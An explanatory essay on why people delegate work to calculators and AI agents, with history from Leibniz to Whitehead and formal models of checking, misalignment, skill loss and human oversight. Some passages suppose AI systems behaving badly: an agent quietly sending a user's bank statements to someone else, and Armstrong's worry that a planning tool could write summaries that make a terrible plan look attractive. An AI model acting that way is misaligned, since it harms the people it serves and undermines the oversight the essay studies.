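# Why People Delegate Tasks to Tools: Saving Attention and Extending Reach

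## The two reasons and where they come from

Delegation means handing a task to a person or machine that has some freedom in how to carry it out. People delegated to servants, clerks and craftsmen long before any machine could do mental work. Since the seventeenth century, inventors and philosophers have given two main reasons for passing work to machines. One is to save attention, when a person could do the job but would rather spend the time and thought elsewhere. The other is to extend reach, when a person could not do the job unaided, or could not do it fast, accurately or extensively enough. Both reasons apply to a pocket calculator and to an AI system that works through a long task on its own. The difference between them matters for supervision because someone who could have done a job has a way of judging it that other people lack.

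### The terms

A self-employed plumber who has to file a tax return every year can add up her receipts on a calculator, give them to an accountant, or give an AI agent access to her bank account and mailbox and tell it to do her taxes. The calculator is a tool, meaning a device or program that does a set task when a person operates it. An AI agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of steps towards a goal someone has set. The plumber's agent would find the invoices, sort the expenses, fill in the form and submit it.

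*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares seven computer science definitions of AI agents and finds autonomy in all of them. Autonomy is how much a system decides and does without asking a person. According to *How are AI agents used?* (2026), it depends on how someone has configured the agent, not on which other programs the agent can use. Even with identical software, the plumber's agent has less autonomy if it must wait for her approval before submitting the form than if it may submit the form without asking.

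The plumber is the principal, the person or body on whose behalf a delegated task is done. The word comes from law and economics, where the "principal-agent problem" is that whoever does the work may have their own motives and hold back information. An AI system can have several principals at once, so the plumber's instructions may not be the only ones that count. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, treats itself, the businesses that build on the model, and end users as Claude's principals.

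*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) defines delegation as more than splitting a job into parts. The principal must also hand over authority and responsibility, and someone must be accountable for the outcome. The paper mostly sets aside outsourcing that a simple subroutine could handle, which excludes calculators, but people use calculators for the same two reasons, to save attention and to extend their reach. Unlike a calculator, an agent has discretion, because it has to interpret vague instructions in ordinary language (*Babysitting AI Agents*, 2026). "Do my taxes," for example, leaves open whether a van is a business expense.

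*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) defines oversight as the means by which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override what an automated system does. If the plumber approves every step of her tax return, she might as well do it herself. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats step-by-step approval as impossible once agents carry out long chains of actions. It recommends fixed points at which a person decides, chosen by how risky and reversible the action is, along with monitoring, batch review and help from other AI systems. For a tax return, the obvious decision point is just before submission.

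### Leibniz, Babbage and Whitehead

In 1685 the philosopher and mathematician Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz described a calculating machine he had been developing since the early 1670s. My Time Machines' *Gottfried Leibniz* provides an English translation of his manuscript, whose Latin title describes multiplication with no labour of the mind and division with almost none. Leibniz thought it unworthy of excellent men "to lose hours like slaves in the labor of calculation" when anyone could do the work with a machine. This is a nearly pure example of the case for saving attention, because the men he had in mind were astronomers who could already do the calculations themselves.

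In the same manuscript, Leibniz also made the case for extending reach. He wrote that the tedium of computation deterred astronomers from making or correcting tables. With the machine, people could correct the old tables and construct new ones, covering ellipses, parabolas and other curves as well as straight lines. *Reinventing machines* (Morar, 2014) quotes another description, in French, in which Leibniz made the broader claim that the human mind can give inanimate matter the power to do far more than the mind would have done itself. He also considered a version that would run without a hand to turn the wheels, but set it aside as more costly, more complicated and perhaps no better in practice.

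The machine never fully worked. Leibniz repeatedly described it as functional, but Morar, a historian of science, concludes that he never finished it. The problem was in carrying tens. On the surviving machine, when a carry turned a wheel from 9 to 0, that wheel did not trigger the next carry as it should have. According to My Time Machines, Arthur Burkhardt's firm, which restored the machine in the 1890s, found that it failed to carry when the multiplier had two or three digits. Leibniz's own worked example in 1685, 365 times 124, had a three-digit multiplier. Builders of replicas have since argued that the design was sound, but Morar is unconvinced because they used modern materials that craftsmen of Leibniz's time did not have.

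Charles Babbage, the English mathematician who designed mechanical computers, also studied factories. In *On the economy of machinery and manufactures* (1832), his chapter *Sources of the Advantages arising from Machinery and Manufactures* named three sources of advantage: additions to human power, economy of human time, and the conversion of worthless materials into valuable products. The first two are close to extending reach and saving attention, although Babbage counted hours and said less about thought. The third has little to do with delegation. Later in the book, he described manufacturers who need a few parts made with rigid accuracy, or perfectly alike. Even "the most skilful hands" can hardly do this, so the manufacturers make special tools, which often cost more than the parts. They make these tools because they cannot get the parts otherwise, not to save money.

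The best-known form of the argument from scarce attention is in Whitehead's *An Introduction to Mathematics* (1911). Whitehead argued that civilisation advances by adding to the important operations that "we can perform without thinking about them", contrary to the copybook advice to think about what we are doing. He compared acts of thought to cavalry charges, which are few, need fresh horses and belong only at decisive moments. His main example was notation. Before Arabic numerals, he wrote, dividing whole numbers took the highest mathematical faculties, and a Greek mathematician would have thought it "a sheer impossibility" that the whole population of Western Europe could divide the largest numbers. Arabic numerals saved attention and also extended the reach of millions of people.

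### Telling the two reasons apart

People delegate to save attention when they could have done the task themselves, to the same standard and in the time available, and to extend their reach when they couldn't. A plumber who has filed her own tax return for ten years and now leaves it to an agent is saving attention. If she has just inherited a flat abroad and doesn't know how two countries tax the rent, she is extending her reach.

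Whether a tool saves attention or extends reach depends on the person and the task, not only on the tool. In Babbage's account of glass-cutting, apprentice glaziers used to cut with a diamond in a conical mount, and many were still poor at it after seven years because the diamond cuts only at a precise angle. An improved tool held the diamond in a squared piece of brass that the user pressed against a ruler, which let a beginner find the angle at once. The new tool spares a master glazier some care, but it lets an apprentice do work he could not do before.

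The plumber cannot deal with her foreign flat herself, but for some accountants such work is routine. By the test, she is still extending her reach. She is better placed than someone who delegates a task no human can do, because she can pay a person to check the work. In an organisation, the answer depends on whether we consider the manager or the company. A manager may order an analysis that she could never produce but that three people down the corridor could. The company is then saving attention, even if the manager is not.

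Long sums are harder to assign to one of the two reasons, because anyone who can add and multiply could in principle compute an enormous table, given several lifetimes. Babbage remarked that almost all the advantages of machinery could be classed as time saved. His example was gunpowder. At the quarries for the Plymouth breakwater, two men bored for a day and a half, and three blasts then freed a block of limestone weighing about 400 tons. He reckoned that such results would often take many months by other means, even with the best tools.

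The words "in the time available" settle such cases, but they make the answer depend on a deadline. For the newspapers Babbage described, debates in Parliament could run until three or four in the morning, a few hours before publication. At 500 sheets an hour, printing one side of 4,000 copies takes eight hours. In a passage that HackerNoon reprints, Babbage described a steam press that did it in one. Printers without steam could have produced the same pages, but not in time for morning publication, so the press extended their reach. People can still redo any single piece of a huge sum or a long print run, as they can with work they could do entirely themselves.

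The answer can also change over the years. If the plumber stops doing her own tax return, the rules will change and her knowledge may fade, as experiments on skill loss suggest. At some point she can no longer do the job herself, and she may not notice.

Some reasons for delegating have to do with neither saving attention nor extending reach. A machine may be cheaper. Experiments show that people also delegate to have someone else to blame. Danger is another reason, and a bomb-disposal officer with the skill and time to defuse a device still has good cause to send a robot. Roboticists often justify their machines by citing "dull, dirty and dangerous" work, but *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous* (Nakajima, Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues, 2026) found that only 2.7% of 919 publications using the phrase defined any of its terms. Delegating the dull work, at least, is a way of saving attention.

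### The complaint that aids weaken the mind

The complaint is much older than calculating machines. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, the inventor Theuth offers writing to the Egyptian king Thamus as an aid to memory and wisdom. Thamus answers that it will produce forgetfulness, because people who trust marks on a page will stop practising their memory. This worry about disuse applies most directly to delegation that saves attention, since a person can only lose an ability she already has. When delegation extends her reach, the worry is that she never acquires the ability. Mitchell and colleagues raise this concern about people who use AI agents for work they have not yet learned.

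In *The Thoughts The Civilized Keep*, the philosopher Shannon Vallor challenges Whitehead's claim that civilisation advances by shedding thoughts. She agrees that shedding elementary work often lets people take up harder work, and she defends calculators in schools against the panic they caused. But she argues that civilised people should keep the thinking that belongs to understanding, which she describes as a lifelong, shared labour in which people keep connecting what they believe to the rest of their world. If she is right, a person cannot delegate that labour and simply receive the result, as an astronomer can with a column of figures.

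Vallor based part of her case on the blunders of GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, such as reversing its position every few sentences. That evidence is now dated, but her main argument does not depend on it, because she expected the machines to become more reliable and thought people would then be even more tempted to leave judgement to them. Her case is incomplete because she gives no usable way to tell whether a particular task involves the kind of thinking worth keeping.

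*A review of Alfred North Whitehead's "Introduction to Mathematics"* (2024) treats Whitehead's sentence as a forecast of automation. Michael Sacasas, in *AI Is Not Conscious, But It Is Becoming Our Unconscious*, objects that Whitehead was discussing notation, which a mind has to learn before it can use it without effort. Sacasas compares this to an athlete's drills, which make movements automatic, and argues that someone who had a machine do the drills would never get to play the game. This seems right, and it matters for oversight because someone who has only ever pressed a calculator's buttons, unlike Whitehead's schoolchildren, cannot redo the division to check the answer.

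### Two ways to check delegated work

Checking by redoing means doing the task again and comparing the results. Checking by testing means applying some test that does not require the ability to produce the result. Leibniz's manuscript happens to contain a good illustration, since he works the same numbers in both directions. Suppose a machine divides 45,260 by 124 and gives 365. One can redo the long division. Or one can multiply 365 by 124, in three easy steps:

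1,460 + 7,300 + 36,500 = 45,260

The multiplication is a complete check, and a person who never learned to divide can do it. Leibniz also built a weaker check into the machine. Each carry had a five-sided disk that showed whether it had gone through, and some historians think the operator could then finish a failed carry by hand. Watching the disks took no arithmetic, but they could reveal only failed carries.

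Someone who delegates a task because she can't do it can't check the result by redoing it. If she hired an accountant, she can hire a second one to go over the work, but then she has delegated again. It is somewhat reassuring if the two agree, though they may have made the same mistake. If they disagree, she can't tell on her own who is right. When no human can do the task, there is no human expert she can hire to check it.

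She can still test the result because judging it can take a different ability from producing it. Aristotle argued in *Politics* that a householder judges a house better than its builder does, and a steersman judges a tiller better than its maker does. These examples may favor his argument because they are all things people can test by using them. Use can also reveal faults too late, as when a householder discovers in the first storm that the roof leaks, after he has paid the builder.

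Tasks differ greatly in what Tomašev and colleagues call verifiability, meaning how difficult it is to validate an outcome and how many resources that takes. Mathematical proofs and formally verified code are highly verifiable, so a principal can accept them without trusting whoever did the work. For open-ended research, which is hard to verify, she needs either a delegate she has reason to trust or extensive supervision. Much of what people now ask of AI systems is also relatively hard to verify, since long texts and programs often have no single correct answer to compare them with.

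Checking the result can also fail to show how the work was done. Anyone can see whether a stone has moved, but Babbage noted that if someone hired ten thousand men to pull together, it would be very hard to discover whether each of them used his whole force. How an AI agent does a task can matter as much as the result. The plumber can't tell from a correct tax return whether the agent sent copies of her bank statements to somebody else.

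People who delegate to save attention rarely redo the whole task either, because that would use up the time they meant to save. They test the result or redo a sample of the work. With her ordinary return, the plumber can compare the declared income with her bank statements, add up one month's receipts herself, and work through the rest if something looks wrong. With the foreign flat, comparing the income with her bank statements would still catch a missing payment, but she cannot tell from this whether the agent claimed the right relief on the rent. She may find that out only when the tax office writes to her.

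## Formal models of when delegating pays

A principal who delegates a task still has to decide how closely to check the result. Checking takes time, but unchecked mistakes get through. Economists have modelled this problem in firms since the 1990s, and several recent papers model it for AI. In these models, the value of checking depends mostly on what she can do about a bad result once she has found it.

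### The overloaded principal

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Real authority tends to go to whoever has the information. If a plumber has the last word on a tax return that an AI agent prepared for her but approves it without reading it, she has formal authority and the agent has real authority.

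Aghion and Tirole argued that subordinates gain real authority when their superior is overloaded, when decisions are urgent, when rules are lenient, or when they have several superiors. A manager with three subordinates can study what they propose and overrule what she dislikes. With thirty, she will usually know too little about a proposal to overrule it, so she lets it through. Someone who runs thirty AI agents is in the same position. An approval step gives her more formal authority, but it gives her more real authority only if she has time to find out what she is approving.

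Aghion and Tirole argued that giving subordinates in a firm real authority makes them show more initiative but reduces the principal's control. The loss of control carries over to AI agents, but the gain in initiative probably does not, since a program's effort does not depend on the prospect of getting its way.

### A worker who could do the task herself

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who can do a task by hand or give it to an AI system, and who then chooses how hard to check the result. This is delegation to save attention. The model has a handful of symbols:

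- p_w is the worker's chance of getting the task right by hand, and p_a is the AI's chance.
- C_w is what doing the task by hand costs her in time and effort. In the default case the AI's work costs nothing.
- d is the share of the work she delegates, from 0 to 1.
- s is the effort she puts into checking, from 0 to 1. In the default case, checking costs her exactly s.
- φ(s) is the chance that she notices when the AI has got the task wrong.
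- b is what a success is worth to her, and ℓ is what a failure costs her.

If she catches a mistake, she redoes the whole task by hand and pays C_w after all. A delegated task can therefore succeed in two ways:

chance of success = p_a + (1 − p_a) × φ(s) × p_w

The second term is the chance that the AI fails, she notices, and her own attempt then succeeds. The overall value of a way of working is b times the chance of success, minus ℓ times the chance of failure, minus the costs.

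In the default case, a success adds 8 to the worker's payoff and a failure subtracts 6. The worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. If the effort of doing the task by hand subtracts 4, her expected payoff from working by hand is 8 × 0.75 − 6 × 0.25 − 4 = 0.5. Her expected payoff from delegating without checking is 8 × 0.65 − 6 × 0.35 = 3.1. Delegating reduces the chance of success by ten percentage points, which lowers her payoff by 1.4, but it saves her effort worth 4.

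She can do better by checking the AI's work. Suppose that checking with effort s gives her a 1 − 1/(1 + 2s) chance of noticing a mistake, so that the first bit of effort catches a lot and each further bit catches less. Her best choice is s ≈ 0.57, at which she notices 53% of the AI's mistakes and success rises to 79%. She spends 0.57 on checking and, on average, another 0.74 on redoing what she catches, and the arrangement is worth 3.74 to her.

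That 79% is better than either she or the AI could manage alone, but Huang and colleagues generously assume that she keeps her usual 75% chance of success when she redoes a task the AI got wrong. In practice, the tasks the AI fails may also be hard for her.

### When the worker and her employer disagree

The worker's employer, which the paper calls the institution, has different stakes. In the default case, a success is worth 14 to it and a failure costs it 12, and it counts only three tenths of the worker's effort as a cost of its own. The same three ways of working then compare like this:

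| Way of working | Chance of success | Worth to the worker | Worth to the institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 75% | 0.5 | 6.3 |
| AI, unchecked | 65% | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| AI, checked at s ≈ 0.57 | 79% | 3.74 | 8.1 |

Both sides rank checked delegation first, but they differ a little because the institution would like her to check as hard as she can. At s = 1, it would get about 8.9 and she would get 3.6.

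The worker and the institution are in real conflict when the worker is bad at checking. Huang and colleagues give each worker a checking ability α and write the chance of noticing a mistake as 1 − 1/(1 + 2αs). The worker in the table has an α of 1. If it falls below about 0.22, even the first bit of checking leaves her worse off, so she stops checking. She still gains by delegating, since unchecked delegation is worth 3.1 to her and doing the task by hand is worth 0.5. But switching from manual work to unchecked delegation lowers the value to the institution from 6.3 to 4.9. She has correctly worked out what is best for her, and is neither lazy nor deceived about the AI.

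Small differences between workers can also produce large differences in behaviour. In the model, each additional share of the work that a worker delegates changes her payoff by the same amount, so she delegates either all of it or none. A poor checker switches when the cost of working by hand reaches 1.4, the value she places on the ten percentage points of success lost by delegating. At a cost of 1.39 she does everything herself, but at 1.41 she delegates everything unchecked, the success rate falls from 75% to 65%, and the institution's payoff drops from about 7.1 to 4.9.

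Better AI can make this worse. Another poor checker, whose manual cost is only 1, works by hand when the AI is 65% accurate, which is worth 7.2 to the institution. If the AI improves to 70%, it is still less accurate than she is but good enough for her to hand everything over, and the institution gets only 6.2. Better checking can also backfire, though less severely. If α rises from 0.34 to 0.36 for someone with the same manual cost, she switches from working by hand to delegating with checks, and success falls from 75% to just over 74%.

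The abrupt jump depends on the simplified setup. When Huang and colleagues add a small cost that grows with the square of the share delegated, some workers delegate only part of their work and the change becomes gradual. Mixing easy and hard tasks also makes the boundaries less sharp. The conflict of interest remains in both cases, so it is the more important result.

An institution can reward checking if it can observe it. A reward of 0.2 per unit of checking effort would lead the worker in the table to start checking at an α of about 0.18 instead of 0.22. The gain is modest, and an employer can more easily observe that a worker opened a document than that she thought about it.

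Huang and colleagues also fit the model to one clinician reading chest X-rays. Success meant agreeing with expert radiologists on all 14 possible findings. Out of 38 cases, the clinician working alone succeeded in 17, the AI in 14, and the clinician with the AI's output in 15. Under the model, these figures imply that the clinician caught about 9% of the AI's mistakes. A difference of two cases is weak evidence, and they present the exercise as an illustration. The model also assumes that checking never turns a right answer into a wrong one, so they had to leave out the cases in which the clinician overturned a correct AI reading.

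### A person who cannot do the task

The paper does not cover someone who has no chance of doing the task by hand. Setting p_w to 0 extends its formulas to this case. The results below come from that extension, not from Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi.

With p_w at 0, the second way of succeeding disappears:

chance of success = p_a + (1 − p_a) × φ(s) × 0 = p_a

No matter how carefully she checks, 65% of the results are good. If she finds a mistake and tries to redo the task, she spends effort on the attempt and fails. Checking for mistakes to redo therefore doesn't help her, and her best choice is to delegate without checking, which gives her a payoff of 3.1.

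Hiring an expert restores the second term. If she is as good at noticing mistakes as the worker in the table, and can pay someone 4 to redo a failed task with a 75% chance of success, her numbers are the same as the worker's. When no human can do the task, p_w is 0 for everyone.

She may still be able to recognise a bad result and throw it away. Suppose that having no result costs her nothing, whereas acting on a bad one costs 6. Delegation with checking is then worth:

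8 × 0.65 − 6 × 0.35 × (1 − φ(s)) − s

With the same detection formula as before, her best choice is s ≈ 0.52, and delegation is worth 3.65, slightly less than the able worker's 3.74. The able worker's checking raises the success rate from 65% to 79%, whereas hers produces no extra good results, and its only effect is to cut the share of bad results she acts on from 35% to 17%.

When the AI is unreliable, this ability determines whether she should delegate at all. If the AI succeeds only 40% of the time, unchecked delegation is worth −0.4, so she would do better to leave the task undone. If she can recognise and discard bad results as before, delegation is worth about 1.

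Three things could undo the gain from checking. First, she might also throw away good results. If she mistakenly discards one in ten, the 3.65 falls to 3.13, and checking gains her almost nothing. Second, having no result might also be harmful. The plumber has to file some return on her foreign flat by the deadline, and if a missing return is as bad as a wrong one, spotting a mistake doesn't help her unless she can get it fixed. Third, she may be far less likely than the worker to notice a mistake. According to Huang and colleagues, thorough checking includes recomputing the result independently, which she cannot do. She can only test the result, so the case for checking depends on whether a good test exists.

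She can also ask the AI again. If the second attempt has an independent 65% chance of success and she accepts it unchecked, delegation is worth about 4.3. That beats the able worker's 3.74 because the AI's second attempt is free, while the worker's costs 4. But an AI system that misread the tax treaty the first time will quite possibly misread it again, and the more its mistakes repeat, the less a second attempt is worth.

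### Accuracy, values and reach

In the model above, the AI is sometimes wrong but has no aims of its own. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2026) consider an agent that may know more than the principal, want something different, and have options she lacks. They call these factors accuracy, value alignment and reach. The principal must decide whether to delegate before she knows what the agent will choose.

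The analysis begins with accuracy alone. There are two possible states of the world, and the principal thinks them equally likely. The agent has better information. When the first state is true, the agent gives it a probability of 80%, and when the second is true, the agent gives it 90%. One option gains 1 in the first state and loses 1 in the second, and the other option does the reverse.

Suppose the plumber has no idea whether a certain tax relief applies to her foreign rent. Her expected payoff is 0 whether or not she claims it. An agent that favours the right choice in both cases will claim the relief when it applies and omit it when it doesn't. This gives a payoff of 1 every time, so she should delegate. She doesn't need to know which choice is right, but she does need to know that the agent favours it, and the example assumes she does.

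Herrmann and colleagues use a theorem that Kevin Dorst and others proved in 2021 to determine when a principal should let an agent make every possible decision for her. If the two want the same things, she should do so if and only if she "totally trusts" the agent. This means that, for every quantity and every amount, if she learned that the agent expects the quantity to be at least that amount, she would expect at least that amount too.

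A small change to the example shows why the condition is so strict. Suppose the agent is too inclined to claim reliefs. It still estimates an 80% chance that the relief applies when it does, but estimates 60% when it does not. Not claiming is now worth 0, and a valid claim gains 1.

If the penalty for a wrong claim is 2, the agent claims at 80% and holds back at 60%. It is right in both cases, so delegating is worth 0.5 on average. The plumber on her own would not claim and would get 0. If the penalty is only 1.2, the agent claims in both cases, and delegating is worth −0.1 on average. She should therefore delegate the decision with the heavier penalty and make the other herself, even though the agent's bias is the same in both. To delegate every decision, she would need an agent with no bias that could affect any of them.

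Differences in values add to the problem. Herrmann and colleagues prove a second theorem, for an agent that is certain of its own beliefs and aims. The principal should delegate every decision to this agent only if, once she had learned exactly what it believes and wants, every preference she had between two courses of action would match the agent's. If they ranked some pair differently, she would rather choose for herself when those two were the only options. If the plumber minds an audit slightly more than her agent does, there is some pair of tax returns from which the agent would pick the wrong one for her.

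Few people need to delegate every possible decision, so this is less discouraging for delegation than it sounds. The paper gives the example of a bet on rain. The principal thinks the chance of rain is 50%. The bet gains 1 − x if it rains and loses x if it stays dry, and she doesn't yet know x. Her agent will estimate the chance of rain at either 60% or 40%. She thinks the agent is far too cautious, because she believes rain is certain if its estimate is 60% and impossible if its estimate is 40%.

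Whatever x turns out to be, delegating never leaves her worse off than choosing with only her own 50% estimate. If x is 0.5, the agent correctly bets on the wet days and stays out on the dry ones. If x is 0.9, the agent never bets, and neither would she on her own estimate. If she heard the agent say 60%, however, she would take the bet at 0.9 and the agent would not. This disagreement does no harm because she decides whether to delegate before she hears the agent's estimate.

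This also suggests a use for oversight that the example leaves out. If she can read the agent's forecast and then place the bet herself, she does better than by delegating, though this takes her attention. Herrmann and colleagues ask only whether to hand a decision over, not whether she can take it back. That second question is the subject of the off-switch game, which models a machine that may or may not let a person switch it off.

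### How wider reach changes the problems

The third factor is the one closest to extending reach, the second reason for delegating. An agent with more options will face decisions that the principal never would have. Herrmann and colleagues use an example with boxes to show how this can help. Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and aims, and both open any box whose average payoff is at least zero. Alice can come across three boxes, with average payoffs of 2, 0 and −1.67. Bob can come across those three and two more, with average payoffs of 2.5 and 5.

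Each person's score is the losses from wrong choices, including missed gains, minus the earnings from right ones, so lower is better. Alice scores −0.11 and Bob −1.57. Alice's average payoff is 0.67 per box, and Bob's is 1.90. She should delegate to him, and would still gain if he kept less than 1.23 per box. Bob reasons no better than Alice, so all of the gain comes from the two extra boxes.

Alice gains by delegating even to an agent that is trying to hurt her if the worst of its options is better for her than the best of her own. Conversely, an agent that shares her values can be a bad choice if its reach leads it into much worse situations.

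The box example understates the risk of wider reach. Anyone may leave a box closed without penalty, so for someone with Bob's good sense, a new box can at worst waste a turn. Outside the example, some situations can't be declined so easily. Suppose an agent with access to the plumber's mailbox writes to a foreign tax office on her behalf and starts a dispute. She now has a problem she wouldn't otherwise have had, can't decline it, and may not know enough to judge how the agent is handling it.

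The principal can limit a tool's reach, but this can also make the tool less useful. In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) study a decision maker who chooses which facts about a patient to reveal to an AI that predicts whether the patient needs treatment. She does not know whether the AI is aligned with her aims. More information makes an aligned AI more useful and a misaligned one more harmful, so how much to reveal depends on how much she trusts it. The plumber faces the same choice when she decides whether to share her whole mailbox or just a folder of invoices.

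### What happens when the assumptions fail

Both models assume rational parties. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that neural-network AI systems may have preferences that are circular or change with context. They argue that their results still set a minimum for how hard delegation is to justify, because if broad delegation is hard to justify with a rational agent that one can understand, it will be harder with an opaque one. That seems right for their negative result. It gives less support to their positive result, because justifying the delegation of one kind of decision depends on predicting how the agent will make it, and an inconsistent agent is hard to predict.

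Assuming that the worker is rational strengthens Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi's warning, because she delegates too much from her employer's point of view even without any bias. Training people to be less credulous about AI would not fix that.

The assumption that error rates are known is more troubling. Huang and colleagues consider a worker who thinks the AI succeeds 70% of the time when the true figure is 65%. If she is the poor checker whose manual cost is 1, working by hand is worth 3.5 to her. She expects 3.8 from unchecked delegation, so she switches, but she gets only 3.1. Her overestimate of five percentage points leaves both her and her employer worse off.

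The able worker can at least measure the AI against her own results. Someone who can't do the task has to estimate the error rate from the mistakes she notices. In the extension above, she catches about half of the AI's failures. If she counts only those, she will think it succeeds 82% of the time instead of 65%. She then has less reason to check, so she checks less and catches fewer failures, and her estimate rises to 89% and then 95%, even though the AI has not improved. At that point checking no longer seems worth it, and she stops.

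This spiral breaks if the missed mistakes come to light in some other way. Many do, such as when a bridge collapses or the tax office writes about an error. The spiral is most dangerous in work whose failures stay hidden for years. One defence is for the principal to occasionally set tasks whose answers she already knows, so that she can count the failures she would otherwise miss.

The models also treat skill as fixed. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) lets it change. A person's skill, measured from 0 to 1, grows when she practises and decays when she delegates. The share she delegates grows when the AI's work is better than hers and shrinks when it is worse. In the long run, only two outcomes are stable. Either she becomes fully skilled and delegates nothing, or her skill falls to its lowest level and she delegates everything.

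Whether a person keeps her skill depends on where she starts. Under the paper's default settings, if she and the AI both have skill 0.5, the boundary between keeping and losing her skill is at delegating a third of her work. She recovers and keeps her skill if she starts at 30%, but loses it if she starts at 40%. A better AI lowers the boundary. With an AI of skill 0.8, it falls to about 3%, so the same person starting at 30% would lose her skill. These outcomes are extreme because she adjusts how much she delegates in response to performance. If she kept her share fixed at 40%, her skill would settle at about 0.43.

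Huang and Vishnoi conclude that using AI can improve a person's work at first but make it worse in the long run than if she had never used AI. This conclusion depends on another generous assumption, that without AI she would eventually become perfect. If the AI is better than she could ever be, losing her skill does not make the output worse. She may still lose the ability to judge the output, but their model does not include checking.

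Heydari (2026), in *Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems*, separates the skill of doing a task from the skill of overseeing it. Delegating can weaken the first while giving a person practice at the second. He also distinguishes people who check less because they have lost the ability from those who still can but stop bothering because reliable AI makes so few errors. The worker in the table stops checking once the AI succeeds more than about 92% of the time, although her employer would still want her to check. Her employer can pay her to resume if she has only lost the incentive, but if she has lost the ability, she needs retraining rather than a bonus.

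Testing how well people work without AI does not show which of the two skills they have. Heydari gives an example with 25 equally common kinds of case. The AI gets 20 of them right and always fails on the other five. Two people each learn to handle 17 kinds, so both score 68% unaided. The person who learned by working through the AI's answers can handle only one of the five kinds the AI gets wrong, while the person who learned by working independently can handle 2.7 of them on average.

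Letting the AI do everything is worth 0.80 per case with either person. Having the person attempt each case as well is worth 0.78 with the first person and 0.85 with the second, after subtracting a small amount for effort. So the first should leave the work to the AI and the second should attempt each case too, even though their test scores are identical. The example makes the strong assumption that whenever the person or the AI has the right answer, the pair will use it. But for oversight, how much a person knows matters less than whether she can get the right answer when the AI gets it wrong.

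Comparisons over time can also mislead. Heydari gives the example of a team whose performance falls from 90 to 85 with AI and from 80 to 70 without it. The apparent benefit of AI rises from 10 points to 15, even though the team performs worse in both conditions.

He also considers what an overloaded principal should review first. In his simulated organisation, every case passes through three stages, each with its own AI and human specialist, and succeeds only if all three stages are right. The organisation can review one stage of one case per period. A review can correct a mistake, teach the specialist something, and supply feedback that improves the AI. Choosing the stage at random yields 26.3 successful cases over the whole run, after discounting later ones and subtracting the cost of review. The best possible plan yields 29.2. Reviewing the stage with the least accurate AI, and breaking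 ties by choosing the one whose specialist is best at catching mistakes, does practically as well.

To follow that rule, a manager must already know how accurate each AI is and how many of its mistakes each specialist would catch. The simulation provides both figures, but a real organisation has to measure them, and this is the main difficulty when no one there can do the work.

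## Arguments about machines that act on their own

Both reasons for delegating are also reasons for a principal to let the machine act without asking. Suppose the plumber's agent makes 200 small decisions to complete her ordinary tax return, and she takes a minute to approve each one. She spends three hours and twenty minutes on a job she wanted to hand over. For the foreign flat, she can approve decisions quickly, but her authority is only formal because she can't judge a claim under a treaty she has never read.

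People who worry about losing control of machines have argued for years about how much a machine should do without being asked. One early proposal was that machines should only advise.

### Tools that only advise

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made this proposal in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, a group that studied the dangers of advanced AI. He modeled it on Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, but lets the driver decide whether to take it. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints the passage.

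Karnofsky described a tool and an agent as programs that both start by calculating which action would most increase some quantity, given the data they have. The tool then displays that action, its likely consequences and the alternatives, whereas the agent carries the action out. If programmers can separate the calculation from the execution, they can leave the execution out. He thought most software already worked as a tool, and that a very intelligent tool would be extremely useful and far safer than an agent. It might misread a question, but it would have no motive to trick anyone.

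One objection was that a tool would need to gather data, which is a kind of action. Karnofsky answered that the tool could recommend what to collect, and that programmers could drop particular steps of human review once those steps had proved reliable. This is sensible engineering, but it also shows how a tool can gradually become an agent as programmers drop more reviews.

In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, pointed out that most software acts without asking permission. Computers reallocate memory and cars change the fuel mix automatically, because human advice usually takes too much effort to get or adds too little. He also imagined a machine that recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer. People could not verify that the protein would fold as the machine predicted. These examples illustrate the two halves of the plumber's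 problem. The second is a little unfair to Karnofsky, since chemists can make and test a protein without being able to predict its shape, although testing it on patients is slow and risky.

In *Tools versus agents*, Stuart Armstrong argued that the problem with a powerful tool is almost entirely one of writing good summaries of its plans. A plan might be a long series of commands, emails and payments that no one could evaluate directly, so people would choose by the summaries. If the system picks summaries according to how people will react, it may describe a terrible plan attractively.

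Commenters objected that Armstrong was assuming an opaque machine that tries to manipulate its readers, whereas a tool would just report the highest-scoring plans. Which side is right depends on how the machine scores plans. A route planner's score for a road doesn't depend on whether the driver likes the description. Armstrong's worry applies more to a system that developers have trained on users' approval, because that training rewards whatever pleases the reader.

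### Why agents may outcompete tools

The essayist Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that even safe and useful tools would lose to agents. One reason is speed. If a person accounts for half the delay in a trading system's decisions, improving the software can at most double the system's speed.

The pressure to remove the person also grows as the machine improves. If a machine takes ten minutes to prepare a decision and a person takes ten minutes to approve it, removing the approval makes the process twice as fast. If the machine becomes a hundred times faster, the process takes ten minutes and six seconds with the approval and six seconds without it, so removing the approval makes it 101 times faster.

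Speed matters more because a person does not always improve the decision. Gwern describes how the human's role changed in "advanced chess", in which a human and a chess program play as a team. In the 1990s grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly chose among moves that programs suggested. From around 2007, teams increasingly lost because the human made a mistake, sometimes just by clicking on the wrong square.

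Gwern also argues that acting makes a system more intelligent. A system that can choose its next experiment learns more than one that must accept whatever data arrives. A medical trial that may stop as soon as the answer is clear can need only a fraction of the patients. Gwern adds a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always refrain from acting and so function as a tool.

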